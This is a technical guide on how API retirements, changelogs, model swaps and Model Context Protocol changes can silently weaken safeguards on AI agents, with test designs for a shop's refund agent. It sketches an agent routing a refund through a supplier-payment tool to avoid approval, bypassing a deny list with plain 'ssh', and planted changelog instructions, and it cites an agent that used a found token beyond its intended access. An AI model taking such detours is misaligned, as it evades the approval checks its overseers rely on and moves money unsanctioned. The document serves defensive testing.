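### Retirement of the agent's own model

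Language model providers retire models in much the same way. Anthropic has promised in its published policy to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI's deprecations page lists shutdown dates and recommended replacements. Sixty days is much shorter than GitHub's or Shopify's notice periods, so an agent may need a new model well before it needs a new API version.

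Switching to a new model changes the calls the agent makes but not the providers' APIs. The shop's approval rule would still stop a 501-dollar refund, but the new model may approve more complaints, split a large refund into smaller ones, or leave out the amount more often. The team therefore has to rerun the tests in which the model itself handles complaints and chooses the calls. If the safeguard is a classifier built on the retiring model, the team is replacing the safeguard too, and none of its old test results still apply.

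Some teams use routing software that sends requests to a second model when the first fails. This keeps the agent running after an unnoticed retirement, but the agent then issues refunds using a model the team may never have tested with these tools. The team should test the second model as thoroughly as the first, or let the agent stop.

### When the usual endpoint has gone

The `Sunset` header doesn't specify what a client will receive after the date passes. Wilde expects an error, a redirect to another address, or no response at all, while Shopify serves a newer version. Each of these can defeat a safeguard in a different way.

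| Response after retirement | What ordinary software may do | How a safeguard can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Error 410 (Gone) | Stop and report the error | The agent looks for another way to make the refund |
| Error 404 (Not Found) | Treat the record as missing | A check for earlier refunds finds none and allows a second one |
| Redirect | Follow it automatically | The request runs on an endpoint that nobody tested |
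| Normal reply from a newer version | Carry on | The safeguard runs on a version that nobody tested |
| No reply | Wait and try again | The safeguard's own lookup fails, and the call goes through |

A 404 error is dangerous because it also occurs in normal operation, when a record doesn't exist. Suppose the shop's safeguard requests an order's past refunds and treats 404 as "no refunds yet". Once the provider retires that address, every order appears to have no refunds, and the limit per order stops working. Wilde notes that an archive may return 404 for an erased record if it no longer has any information that the address existed. The safeguard should block the refund call unless it receives a valid list of past refunds, even an empty one.

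An agent that receives an error is harder to predict than ordinary software because it can look for another way to complete the task. For example, the provider might retire the refund endpoint on 1 April 2027, causing the shop's `create_refund` tool, which the approval rule covers, to fail. The agent also has a tool for paying suppliers, which can send money to any bank account, and the customer has included an account number in the complaint. The agent could then pay the customer 4,000 dollars through the supplier tool and treat the task as done, without triggering the approval rule.

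The team may not have thought of the supplier tool as a way to make refunds, because the agent didn't need it for that while the refund tool worked. The retirement made the agent more likely to choose the supplier tool, though the tool itself hadn't changed.

No published experiment seems to have tested how agents respond to a retired endpoint. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that models often correct a failed call when they see the error, but the tools in their study never disappeared. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found on the user's machine, going beyond the access its owner had in mind, but no retired endpoint prompted it. These cases make it plausible that an agent would work around a retired endpoint, but they don't show how often this happens. Current models may well stop and report the problem most of the time, and a team can measure that for its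 own agent.

To test how the agent responds to a retired endpoint, the team gives it ordinary complaints in a test environment and makes the refund tool return 410 to every call. It then repeats the run once each with a 404, a redirect and no reply. For each run, it records every tool the agent tries afterwards and whether a safeguard stopped any call that would have moved money. It should also make the safeguard's own lookups fail in the same ways, since the provider may retire those endpoints on the same date. The team can run these tests without a `Sunset` header, so it can learn about the supplier tool long before a provider announces anything.

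If the agent finds a detour, the most dependable remedy is to remove it. The shop can give the agent a token that can't pay suppliers, or apply the approval rule to every tool that sends money. An instruction to stop when a tool fails may help, but only if the model follows it, and the team would have to retest it after every model change.

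## Changelogs and release notes as sources of new tests

A changelog, also called release notes, is a provider's dated public list of changes. It is written mostly in sentences, so it can include details that retirement headers leave out. For example, a team might learn from one sentence that a deletion now takes 48 hours to become final. The team still has to find that sentence, check it, and add a test for the change.

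### Three ways to publish a change

Stripe lists its changes in a table that shows each change's title, affected products, category and whether it is breaking. Each title links to its own page. Shopify's *Developer changelog* is a feed of short, tagged summaries that programs can follow through RSS. Railway publishes a text file for each issue of its changelog, with a few labelled fields at the top and prose below.

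| Entry | What a program can read | What only the prose gives |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, July 2026: new details on refunds | Version, products, breaking mark, names of the added fields | Which kinds of refund the fields cover |
| Shopify, March 2026: customer data erasure | Date, one tag ("Platform") | The 10-day period before erasure |
| Railway, May 2026: volume deletion | Title, date, issue number, web address | The operation, the route and the 48 hours |

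Stripe's *Adds customer and payment method details to the Refunds API* (2026) lists three new fields for refund records and mentions that they are available for "both linked and unlinked card refunds". That remark matters more to the shop than the fields do. An unlinked refund, as the name suggests, isn't tied to an earlier payment, so a rule that adds up the refunds on the original order would miss it. A team that didn't know about unlinked refunds now has a reason to test one.

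Stripe's changelog entries for breaking changes include a section explaining why the change is breaking. In *Adds specific descriptions for risk requirements during legal, PEP, and sanctions review* (2025), that section shows that sanctions reviews used to appear under a general label, `other_supportability_inquiry`, and now have their own, `sanctions_review`. A safeguard that holds back payments based only on the old label will let through payments to a business with the new one.

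Changelog titles can be a poor guide to what changed. Stripe's *Updates to Payment Record APIs* (2025) adds an operation for reporting refunds of payments made outside Stripe, but a search of titles for "refund" would miss it.

According to the Shopify entry, Shopify will process a request to erase a customer's data 10 days after submission, whatever the date of the customer's last order. The entry's title suggests that a recent order used to cause a longer delay. If an agent files these requests, the time to catch a mistaken request has probably become shorter for some customers. The entry has no version tag or "Action Required" tag, so a filter that kept only entries with those tags would discard it.

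The Railway file contains a second safety-relevant change. Customers used to need Railway's command-line tool to log in to a running service remotely, but they can now use any program that supports SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. If a coding agent's deny list covers `railway ssh` but not plain `ssh`, and somebody has registered a key, the agent could open the same session with plain `ssh`.

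### Changes that need a sentence

The formal descriptions that providers publish for software to read cover an API's structure but not its behaviour, as *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* points out. Changes to authentication rules or rate limits can leave every operation's name and parameters as they were. Providers do report such changes in changelogs:

- Undo periods. Shopify's 10 days and Railway's 48 hours both appear in prose.
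- Defaults and optional values. In 2024 Stripe changed how it captures a payment when a request doesn't specify a method. In April 2026 Shopify made the payment method optional when an app creates a subscription contract, a real case of the change that let the shop's invented refund past its approval rule.
- Permissions. Since the same Shopify version, an app can use the custom data records it owns without holding any access scope for them. A team that withheld the scope to keep its agent away from those records has lost that protection.
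- Limits. Several product discounts can now apply to one line of a Shopify cart. A rule that caps each discount at 20 per cent would let an agent take off up to 40 per cent with two.

The model behind an agent can also change while its API name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how the AI company DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Customers who watched only the name would have missed these changes, which the release notes recorded.

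Changelogs can also reveal breaks that a rerun of the old tests would miss. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) found that existing tests could not detect 19 per cent of the breaking changes maintainers had documented.

### Late, gradual and vague entries

Some changelog entries appear after the change they describe, as Railway's did by at least two days. On 23 March 2026 Shopify announced that it had already removed the `pre_tax_price` fields from one of its APIs. Shopify also published an entry on multiple discounts on 30 April for a version released on 1 April. API Evangelist dates the entries for its own API by the day a change reached production, which is accurate but gives readers no warning.

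The date of an entry may also differ from the day the change reaches a particular customer. Stripe's second changelog, which covers product news, labels each feature as a private preview, a public preview or generally available. A feature in private preview may work on one account and not on another. Shopify announced in March that it would move its partners' organisations to new access controls "starting March 30th", but the summary gave no end date.

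Customers who reach an API through another company can get its changes more than a year late. In its API version of 31 March 2025, Stripe stopped creating a refund record when a merchant cancels a payment or captures only part of it. *Support new version on stripe payment intent*, from the payments intermediary Spreedly, describes the same change to Spreedly's customers as part of its move to Stripe's April 2026 version. If a Spreedly customer's safeguard enforces a daily cap by counting refund records, its count will drop when Spreedly switches versions, and only Spreedly's changelog gives that date.

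The wording of a changelog entry can mislead readers even when the date is right. Shopify gave the title "Minor rounding change" to a change in how its point-of-sale software handles fixed discounts. According to the summary, Shopify now calculates these discounts per unit, and future API versions will expect clients to send the amount per unit. If an agent kept sending 10 dollars as the discount for a line of five items, the customer would get 50 dollars off instead of 10. In another entry, Shopify announced that Shopify Scripts, a way to customise discounts and payments, "will be deprecated" on 30 June 2026, but according to the summary, scripts will stop running by then. In HTTP header terms that is a sunset, so a team that read "deprecated" in the header's sense would wrongly expect its scripts to keep working.

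Railway's entry mixes facts with promotion, including an explanation of why the company cares about guardrails and tips for a better login experience. The word "Undoable" in its title also overstates the feature, since only an administrator can undo a deletion.

### How complete are changelogs?

No published study seems to have measured what share of a live web API's changes its changelog reports. *Classification of Changes in API Evolution*, by Koçi, Franch and colleagues, came close. It proposed comparing successive versions of the code of DHIS2, a health information system, with its release notes, documentation and usage logs. This method depends on DHIS2 being open source, and it counts only changes to the API's declared form, so it would miss a change such as a shorter undo period. *A Case Study of Web API Evolution*, by Sohan, Anslow and Maurer (2015), examined how providers document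 and communicate changes, and made recommendations for practitioners.

Research on packages gives a rough idea of the gaps:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venturini and colleagues | npm changes that broke client packages, against issue reports, code reviews and changelogs | 78.1% documented somewhere |
| *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Refactoring Activities* (2017) | Changes in two Java libraries that broke code clients used, excluding refactoring, against documentation | 82% matched for Guava, 58% for httpclient |
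| *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) | Open-source releases that fixed a security flaw, against their release notes | 9.6% had notes that described other changes but not the fix |

These figures concern changes that broke code or fixed a vulnerability, which maintainers have strong reasons to mention. A change to what an API call does is easier to omit if client code keeps working, so release notes may well cover safety-relevant changes less often. Live services are also harder to study, because nobody outside the company can compare the code before and after.

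Companies that sell access to AI models have thin changelogs too. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine such companies and found that eight kept a changelog, but only two marked safety-relevant changes and only two offered a machine-readable feed. They give the number that documented behaviour changes in existing versions as three in one place and four in another. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall leave to future work measuring the share of deployed versions that lack a changelog entry, because it would take continuous monitoring.

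Some changelogs have visible gaps, so a team can't infer from an empty month that nothing changed. In June 2024 Stripe removed what it called "undocumented fuel fields" from its card-issuing API. API Evangelist states that its log begins on 2 July 2026 and omits earlier changes.

### An experiment with release notes

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, provide the best evidence on how much a test written from a relevant changelog or release-note entry adds. They studied language models that repair a program after an upgrade of the software it runs on, and asked how often a check before release would let a wrong repair through. They preregistered their main hypotheses and decision rules.

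The 73 tasks used CPython (the standard implementation of Python), Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and SQLite (a database engine). Documented changes affected 66 tasks, and the other seven were controls. In 25 tasks the change was silent, meaning every call still succeeded but the result was different. For example, Python's `sum` now adds decimal fractions more accurately, so a new total may not match one stored in a ledger.

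Each task had a requirement, an old program that met it, and a finite set of code fragments for building a repaired program. Chen, Zhu and colleagues could therefore run every possible repair on the new software and use hidden tests to identify the wrong ones. They then applied various release checks, each of which ran a repair on a few inputs and compared the outputs with the requirement. To work out the correct answers, the checks ran the old program on the old software.

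On the 52 affected tasks held back for the final test, the choice of inputs made a large difference:

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs released |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% |
| Plus one edge-case input that the researchers wrote from the release note | 6.5% |
| Plus one input from a low-cost model | 13.0% |
| Plus up to three inputs from the same model | 7.0% |
| Plus up to three, without those the model marked as no longer binding | 15.7% |

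None of the extra inputs increased the share of correct repairs that were blocked, which stayed at 1.0 per cent. The low-cost model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, was given the release note and the requirement but not the program or the hidden tests. This matters because the researchers wrote both the edge cases and the hidden tests. Three of the model's inputs happened to match hidden ones, and without them its figure rises from 7.0 to 9.0 per cent.

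The last row of the table shows the variant that failed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues asked the model to mark any input for which the old answer no longer had to hold, and the check ignored the marked inputs. They expected this to prevent false alarms, but the model tended to mark the inputs that exposed the change, and the result did not meet the preregistered ceiling of 10 per cent.

The main figures also depend on the menus. When the researchers added 233 wrong fragments that matched the old output on typical inputs, testing with the single edge-case input still let through 5.8 per cent of all wrong programs, but 16.8 per cent of those built from these fragments. Some of the programs that got through had a slightly wrong limit, and others failed only in a part of the affected range that the input didn't cover. Two weaker models that were asked to write test inputs for the same menus failed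 their preregistered tests.

In a final stage the models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. The edge-case input cut the share of wrong programs that were released from 51.7 to 11.4 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and from 65.3 to 11.3 per cent for qwen3.6, two models that anyone can download. For GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the three, it cut the share only from 71.3 to 48.1 per cent. That result rests on 23 wrong programs. Because the model wrote few wrong programs, only about 6 per cent of all its attempts ended in a wrong release. Still, the result suggests that one obvious test more often misses a stronger model's mistakes. The study did not meet its own standard for strong evidence, partly because the guard failed and partly because an AI audit disputed many of the hidden tests. Human reviewers of a sample rejected the audit's main complaint, that the tests were too strict.

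### What applies to safeguards

The shop's test refunds of 20, 499, 501 and 4,000 dollars are typical inputs. Since a changelog entry made the amount optional, adding one refund with no amount would be more useful than adding another dozen ordinary ones.

The shop may also leave its rule unrepaired after an API change. In the study, the old program visibly failed on typical inputs in 34 of the 52 tasks, so typical tests would have left the problem hidden in about a third of them. With up to three inputs from the low-cost model, the program failed in 50.

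The method for finding the expected results is harder to copy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues could run the old and new software side by side. A shop can do this only for changes it can hold back by pinning a version. For other changes, such as Railway's, the shop has to take the expected result from its own requirement or from the stored results of its last test.

The study covers software that runs on the researchers' own machines and gives nearly the same answer every time, and the researchers make no claim about web APIs. A test of a live service may take days or depend on account settings. The study's tasks came from release notes, so every change was documented. A team might hope for a similar drop, from 41.0 to 6.5 per cent, when the provider has described the change, but the study did not test changes that providers left out of their notes.

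### From one sentence to a test

Railway's entry contains the sentence "Volume deletions over the API now soft-delete for 48 hours." Suppose the shop keeps its databases on Railway and responds by letting the agent delete volumes without approval unless they are labelled as production. Staff review the deletions at 9:00 every working day and restore any volume the agent should have kept.

1. The team splits the sentence into its claims. The action is deleting a volume, the route is the API, the data stays recoverable, and the limit is 48 hours.
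2. It writes down what the relaxed rule relies on, which is that a person sees each deletion before it becomes final.
3. It looks for a case in which the 48 hours and that requirement conflict. No one reviews deletions between 9:00 on Friday and 9:00 on Monday, a gap of 72 hours.
4. It turns the conflict into tool calls with fixed times, including one on each side of the boundary.

| Tool call | What should happen | What the relaxed rule does |
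|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00, test volume | Goes through | Goes through |
| Tuesday 10:00, production volume | Stops for approval | Stops for approval |
| Friday 18:00, test volume | Stops for approval | Goes through |
| Saturday 8:00, test volume | Stops for approval | Goes through |
| Saturday 10:00, test volume | Goes through | Goes through |

The Friday deletion becomes final on Sunday at 18:00, before anyone has seen it. The tests include two Saturday calls because of the near misses in the experiment. If someone fixed the rule by requiring approval on Fridays, the Friday test would pass, but the 8:00 call on Saturday would still lose its data an hour before the review. The 10:00 call leaves staff only one hour to act on Monday, so the shop may want a stricter requirement that gives them more time.

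These calls test the rule but not the sentence. To test the sentence, the team deletes a volume in a test project with the agent's own token, confirms that the listing shows a deletion date 48 hours ahead, and asks one of the morning reviewers to restore it. The restoration will fail if that person isn't an administrator.

The team should also test deletions that the sentence doesn't cover. The grace period applies to deleting a volume, so there is none if an agent connects to the database and drops its tables. To test this, the team can ask the agent to free up storage and record whether it deletes the volume or empties it.

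### Changelog text as untrusted data

A team that depends on many providers will probably want a model to read the changelogs and draft such tests. Outsiders write those changelogs, and the model may follow instructions in them as if they came from the team. Even honest changelogs contain many instructions. When Shopify announced that it would remove a `--force` flag to prevent accidental deletions, it told readers to "Update CI/CD scripts to use `--allow-updates`". The advice may be sound, but an agent with access to those scripts, which release the team's software, could act on it before anyone had checked it.

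An attacker who can edit a package's release notes could use them to tell the model that deletions are now reversible and need no approval. An unintentional error, such as the one in Railway's August 2025 entry on restoring deleted volumes, can cause the same damage.

The test-writing model in Chen, Zhu and colleagues' study ran in isolation without web access. It had to answer in a fixed format, and its answer was discarded if it used any tool. Ordinary software then removed inputs that were malformed or gave unstable results. A safeguard team can copy this arrangement, allowing the model to propose new tests but never to remove a test or relax a rule. A false changelog entry would then waste a test run, but it could not switch off an approval step.

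## Change notices in the Model Context Protocol

Release notes come from the provider, but an agent may reach the provider's API through someone else's software. The shop's agent could issue refunds by calling a `create_refund` tool on an MCP server, which then calls the payments API. The provider, a third party or the shop itself might run that server. Three things can then change separately:

| What changes | Who changes it | Signal |
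|---|---|---|
| The protocol between agent and server | MCP's maintainers | Dated revisions, a changelog and a registry of deprecated features |
| The server's tool definitions | The server's operator | A notice that the tool list has changed, and a freshness hint |
| The payments API behind the server | The provider | None in MCP |

For the last row, the team has to follow the provider's own versions, headers and changelog directly. The server's operator may pass on the provider's news, but MCP doesn't require it. A tool definition can also stay the same while the effect of the call changes, as could have happened when Railway delayed its deletions.

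### Dated revisions of the protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) names its revisions by date, and the current one is `2026-07-28`. The date marks the last incompatible change, according to the protocol's versioning guide. Maintainers don't update the date for compatible changes, so the current revision can change under the same name. When a new revision replaces it, the old one no longer changes.

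The Model Context Protocol's `2026-07-28` revision accidentally dropped the optional `_meta` field from five message types, and its changelog didn't list the change. The draft of the protocol's next changes restores the field. A server that kept an audit reference in that field when it recorded a user's confirmation could have lost the reference without any notice.

Under the new revision, every request names the revision it uses. A server that doesn't support it must return an error listing the revisions it does support, and the client can then try one of those. Older servers may not return an error. *Versioning & breaking changes*, from the retail data company EDITED, says that if a client asks EDITED's server for a revision it doesn't recognize, the server answers with `2025-06-18`, the newest it supports. The server also returns the same tools with the same fields whichever revision the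 client negotiates. A team should therefore log the revision in the server's answer as well as the one its client requested.

### The lifecycle policy and the features it came too late for

The 2026 revision introduced a policy for retiring features, under which each feature is active, deprecated or removed. Maintainers must wait at least twelve months after a revision deprecates a feature before they can remove it. They can shorten this to ninety days if the feature has a security flaw that can't be fixed in place and that is either being exploited or described in a published advisory. A public registry lists each deprecated feature with its replacement and its earliest removal date.

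The first features to go through this process include Roots, which lets a client tell a server which folders it may use; Sampling, which lets a server ask the client's model for text; and Logging. They can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and maintainers may keep them longer. In the terms of the HTTP headers, these features have a deprecation date but no firm sunset date.

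MCP also has no equivalent of those headers. The Model Context Protocol's lifecycle proposal lists this among its open questions, and acknowledges that developers who neither use an official library nor read the changelog get no warning before a removal. Official libraries must mark deprecated functions. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the Python library also prints a warning that developers see by default, and a team can make its automatic tests fail whenever that warning appears. This takes one line of configuration. But if the library supports only the latest revision, a developer who rarely updates it could miss the warning by going from a version released before the deprecation to one released after the removal.

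Two official sources give different timelines for phasing out the older HTTP+SSE transport, one of the ways clients and servers exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement gives it a "year-long offramp", while the lifecycle proposal sets a grace period of three months from its own approval. A team whose agent still uses this transport should plan for the shorter period.

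The revision that introduced the policy also removed several features without deprecating them first. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, it removed sessions, which let a server remember a client between requests, and the opening handshake, in which the two sides agreed on a revision. It also removed `ping`, a message for checking that the other side is still there, and the ability to resume a broken connection.

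None of this breached the policy, which took effect with the same revision, and according to the registry, maintainers have removed nothing under it so far. In their post on the release candidate, the maintainers wrote that the rework "needed a clean break" and that they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm. They froze the text on 21 May and released it on 28 July. That gave developers 68 days, less than the ninety-day minimum the policy now sets for urgent security removals, although the maintainers had published their plan the previous December. Earlier, MCP had added batching, which combines several messages into one request, in March 2025 and removed it that June with no deprecation period.

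The policy should make later removals slower, but it's a rule the maintainers made for themselves, and its first year has not yet passed. It's also unclear how much of a deprecated feature still works. According to the release candidate post, the methods for Roots, Sampling and Logging would continue to work in the new revision. But the changelog lists `logging/setLevel` and the notice that a client's roots have changed as removed, though the deprecation proposal had listed both as only deprecated. In the Python library, a server that calls the old Sampling or Roots function on a `2026-07-28` connection gets a deprecation warning and then an error, because the new protocol has no channel for such requests. The calls still work on connections that use an older revision, so a team can't tell whether a deprecated feature works without checking which revision its connection uses.

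The policy covers only the protocol's own features, not the tools that a server offers. The operator of the shop's refund server could rename `create_refund`, change its default amount or delete it tomorrow without breaching the policy.

### Effects on a refund server

Several of the 2026 changes matter to a safeguard even if no tool definition changes. Under earlier revisions, a client that lost its connection could reconnect and get the reply it had missed, if the server supported this. Now the reply is lost. According to the changelog, clients are to send the request again as a new one, with no exception for calls that are unsafe to repeat. If the connection drops just after the provider has paid a refund, the repeated call can pay the customer twice, unless the server uses the same idempotency key both times. To test this, the team can cut the connection after the provider has paid and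 count the refunds.

The revision also changed how a server asks a user to confirm something during a call. The server used to send its question over an open connection. Now it replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached, so one confirmed refund reaches the server as two calls to `create_refund`. If the shop's daily cap adds up the amounts in the tool calls, it will count a 400-dollar refund as 800 dollars and reach its limit too soon. The team could make the cap ignore repeated calls, but it must still count a separate refund of the same amount.

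Some agents will receive new questions for their users through this mechanism. Supabase, which hosts databases, had found such questions hard to support because its server keeps no sessions. In a comment accompanying the release announcement, it says it looks forward to asking users before running a query that would delete data. The team should check what its agent does when nobody is there to answer, and whether the agent's software might answer yes by itself.

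Servers can no longer vary their tool list between connections. Some servers offered only a login tool at first and added more powerful tools after the user logged in. Such a server may now filter its list by the caller's access token, or list every tool and refuse unauthorized calls. A team that relied on the agent not seeing a delete tool should test whether the server refuses calls to it before login.

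Servers that need to keep state between calls now return an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. The maintainers consider this better than hidden session state because the model can reason about the identifier, but the model can also send the wrong one. A test for the refund server would send the identifier for another customer's order and check that the server rejects it.

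### The list-changed notice

A server can tell connected clients that its tools have changed by sending `notifications/tools/list_changed`. Under the 2025-11-25 revision of the Model Context Protocol's tools specification, servers that have declared support for this notice "SHOULD" send it when the list of available tools changes, which is a recommendation that allows exceptions. After receiving the notice, a client has to request the list again to find out what changed.

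This wording doesn't settle whether an edited description counts as a change to the list. On a narrow reading, the list changes only when a tool is added or removed, while on a broad reading it includes everything the server returns to `tools/list`, including descriptions and schemas. The Model Context Protocol's draft on the new subscription mechanism offers the notice "when tools change" but uses "when list changes" for resources, the files and data a server shares. That favours the broad reading, though the difference may be accidental. Two servers could follow different readings and both comply. This ambiguity matters because edited descriptions are common. They and added tools were the dominant changes in the version histories that *MCPEvol-Bench* collected from npm.

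Since the 2026 revision, a client receives notices only if it requests them. It opens a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request that lists the kinds of notice to send. The server must first send an acknowledgement that leaves out any kinds it doesn't support. If a client requested tool notices and the acknowledgement omits them, none will come. When a connection closes, the subscription ends, and the client has to subscribe again. It should also request the whole tool list again, because it may have missed a notice in between.

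The notice can help only while a client is connected. If the shop starts a new agent for each complaint, every run fetches the current list, and a change made overnight produces no notice. The team can detect the change only by comparing today's list with a stored copy.

Some clients have also ignored the notice. In a forum post, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user of Cursor's command-line tool described testing it with a server that offered one tool. When the agent called that tool, the server sent the notice and added a second tool, which stayed unavailable until the user restarted the session. The user reported the same behaviour in Claude Code. These are one user's reports, and either company may have changed its software since. A reply in the thread said the specification implies clients should fetch the list again but doesn't seem to require it.

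Servers don't always send the notice either. EDITED's server declares that it doesn't, and GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* is a work item for adding the notice to its server.

### Freshness hints

The 2026 revision requires servers to state, in a field called `ttlMs`, how many milliseconds a client may reuse a tool list after receiving it. According to the proposal that introduced the field, change notices alone don't show how stable a list is, since a server that changes its tools daily looks the same as one that changes them every second.

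The value is a hint. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a server may change its tools before the time is up, and a client may go on using an expired list if it can't fetch a new one. If a notice arrives, the client should immediately treat its copy as out of date.

Suppose the refund server sets `ttlMs` to 300,000 (five minutes) and the agent fetches the list at 10:00. At 10:01 the operator changes `amount` from cents to whole dollars. At 10:03 the agent tries to refund 9 dollars on a 900-dollar order. It still has the old definition, so it sends 900. The approval rule compares 900 with 50,000 and allows the call, and the server refunds 900 dollars. A client that handled the change notice, or that fetched the list before every refund as the caching rules allow, would have had the correct definition by then.

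In the Python library, `ttlMs` defaults to 0, which means that a list is out of date as soon as it arrives, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. A zero may therefore mean only that nobody chose a value. A long period doesn't guarantee that the list will stay the same, so a team shouldn't use `ttlMs` to decide how long to trust a test result.

### Hints about what a tool does

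Tool definitions can include four yes-or-no hints, which date from the 2025-03-26 revision:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additive | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

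The defaults are set for the worst case, so a client that follows them will treat a tool without hints as able to destroy data. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on these hints, many servers omit them, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. The reference for the protocol's C# library states more bluntly that a client should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give the hints. They recommend network controls or sandboxing for actual guarantees.

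Even accurate hints lack detail. A refund creates a new record and deletes nothing, so an operator could reasonably mark `create_refund` as additive, and a client that warns only about destructive tools would let the agent send money without a prompt. For a tool that wraps Railway's `volumeDelete`, `destructiveHint` would have been true before and after Railway added the 48-hour delay, because none of the hints can show that an action can be undone for two days.

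A change in a hint is more informative. If a trusted server switches `destructiveHint` from false to true, the operator has probably learned something or changed the tool, and the team should find out which. A switch from true to false needs even more attention, as does a switch of `readOnlyHint` from false to true. Clients mostly use these two hints to decide whether to ask for confirmation, so one mistaken edit by the operator could remove an approval step that the shop had tested.

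### Digests of tool definitions

A malicious server operator can also change a tool after a team has approved it. To detect changed definitions, whatever the motive, the software computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of each approved definition and blocks or reports any tool whose digest no longer matches.

A proposal, SEP-1766, would require every server to publish such a digest for each tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from a project that builds controls for MCP servers. The proposal isn't among the changes listed for the July revision, but MCP Hangar decided to implement it anyway. In its design, an administrator must approve each new digest, and organisations can choose to log, warn about or block a mismatch. The project rejected the simpler option of trusting the first digest it sees, citing the security risk.

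A team can compute digests from the server's `tools/list` response without waiting for the standard. Each digest should cover the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, and hints. The software should sort the fields first so that a different order doesn't look like a change. If a schema refers to a document at another address, the digest won't reveal edits to that document.

EDITED publishes a fingerprint for its server and suggests that customers check it in their automatic tests. The fingerprint covers the names and schemas of all tools but leaves out descriptions and titles, because customers might learn to ignore it if it changed whenever EDITED improved its wording. That is sensible for a programmer whose code reads the schemas. But if EDITED ran the shop's refund server, a reworded description could stop the model from waiting for staff without changing the fingerprint.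 The team could keep two digests for each tool, one for the schemas and hints and one for the text. When only the text changes, it would rerun the tests in which the model decides whether to call the tool.

EDITED also documents that the fingerprint covers its whole catalogue, including tools a given customer can't use, and can change when EDITED restarts the server while one of its parts is unreachable. An unchanged fingerprint doesn't mean every tool is working. From version 1.0 of its tool catalogue, EDITED promises 30 days' notice of breaking changes, which it gives by email and release notes rather than through the protocol.

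The fingerprint also depends on MCP's opening handshake, which the new revision removed. EDITED sends the fingerprint in the reply to that handshake, so adopting `2026-07-28` will require sending it some other way. If a customer's check treats a missing fingerprint as unchanged, the check would stop working when EDITED adopts the revision, without raising an alarm.

A digest of a tool's definition doesn't cover the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. The team can also pin the package or container image for a server it installs itself. It can't do this for a remote server, so it has to test what the tool does.

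### How often tools change, and what happens to agents

*MCPEvol-Bench* provides the largest count of these changes, covering 9,273 versions of 515 servers collected from npm, or about 18 versions per server. By the latest version, 54.6 per cent of the tools in the first version had changed or gone, with 32.5 per cent modified and 22.1 per cent "deprecated", which appears to mean deleted. The paper doesn't give the time between the first and latest versions, so a team can't convert these figures into a monthly rate.

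The researchers also checked remote servers from 1,869 repositories every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent. They blame incompatible updates, but their evidence is mostly status codes such as "bad request", which have many possible causes. An unavailable refund server, like a retired endpoint, could lead the shop's agent to look for another way to send the money.

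To measure the effect on agents, the researchers took 123 servers that work without an account key and wrote 201 tasks, most of which needed several servers. Old versions of the servers often no longer ran, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 create new versions by editing the code. In each round it applied one of eleven kinds of change, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description, with instructions to preserve compatibility and existing functions. Another model tested each result. Twelve models then attempted the tasks on the original servers and again after three and five rounds of changes, and a model scored their work from 1 to 10.

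After five rounds, GPT-5.4's average score for completing the task fell from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4 per cent), but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by only about 5 per cent. Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, while rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81 and deleting a tool by 0.13. This is almost the reverse of the usual order of severity, in which providers treat additions as harmless and removals as breaking.

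In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally searched by city name and got every train. Then a parameter's new description mentioned another tool that could look up station codes. The agent used that tool, and all its calls were valid, but it searched only one station in each city and missed the other trains.

Planning and reasoning errors each rose by roughly 35 per cent, while malformed calls and wrong tool choices did not increase significantly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found mostly invalid or incomplete calls, but they tested a small model and a different set of changes. A schema check may therefore catch less when the agent uses a stronger model.

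Part of the decline may come from task selection. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete on the original servers, which favours those servers in any comparison. They also ran 86 tasks on 50 real older versions, where the three strongest models scored 4 to 12 per cent lower than on current versions. They treat this as confirmation, but the test moved agents to older versions, which may have been worse.

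*MCPEvol-Bench* measures whether agents complete tasks, not whether safeguards fail. An agent that refunds 4,000 dollars without approval could score well, while one that gives up on the refund scores badly but does no harm. The benchmark also excludes servers that need account keys, which probably rules out most of those that can move money or delete a customer's data. The results do give a team reason to expect agents to behave differently after a compatible change, including more trial and error, which is risky when each attempt can send a payment. To check its safeguards, the shop would have to run its refund tests on the old and new tool definitions and count the payments that went through without the required approval.

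## Turning change signals into scheduled retests

A team that watches versions, headers, changelogs and tool definitions will collect far more notices than it can test by hand, and it will still miss some changes. It needs a procedure for deciding which notices lead to a retest, how soon, and what the agent may do in the meantime. It also needs scheduled retests to catch changes that nobody announces.

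### Coverage, precision and warning time

Three measures describe how useful a trigger is:

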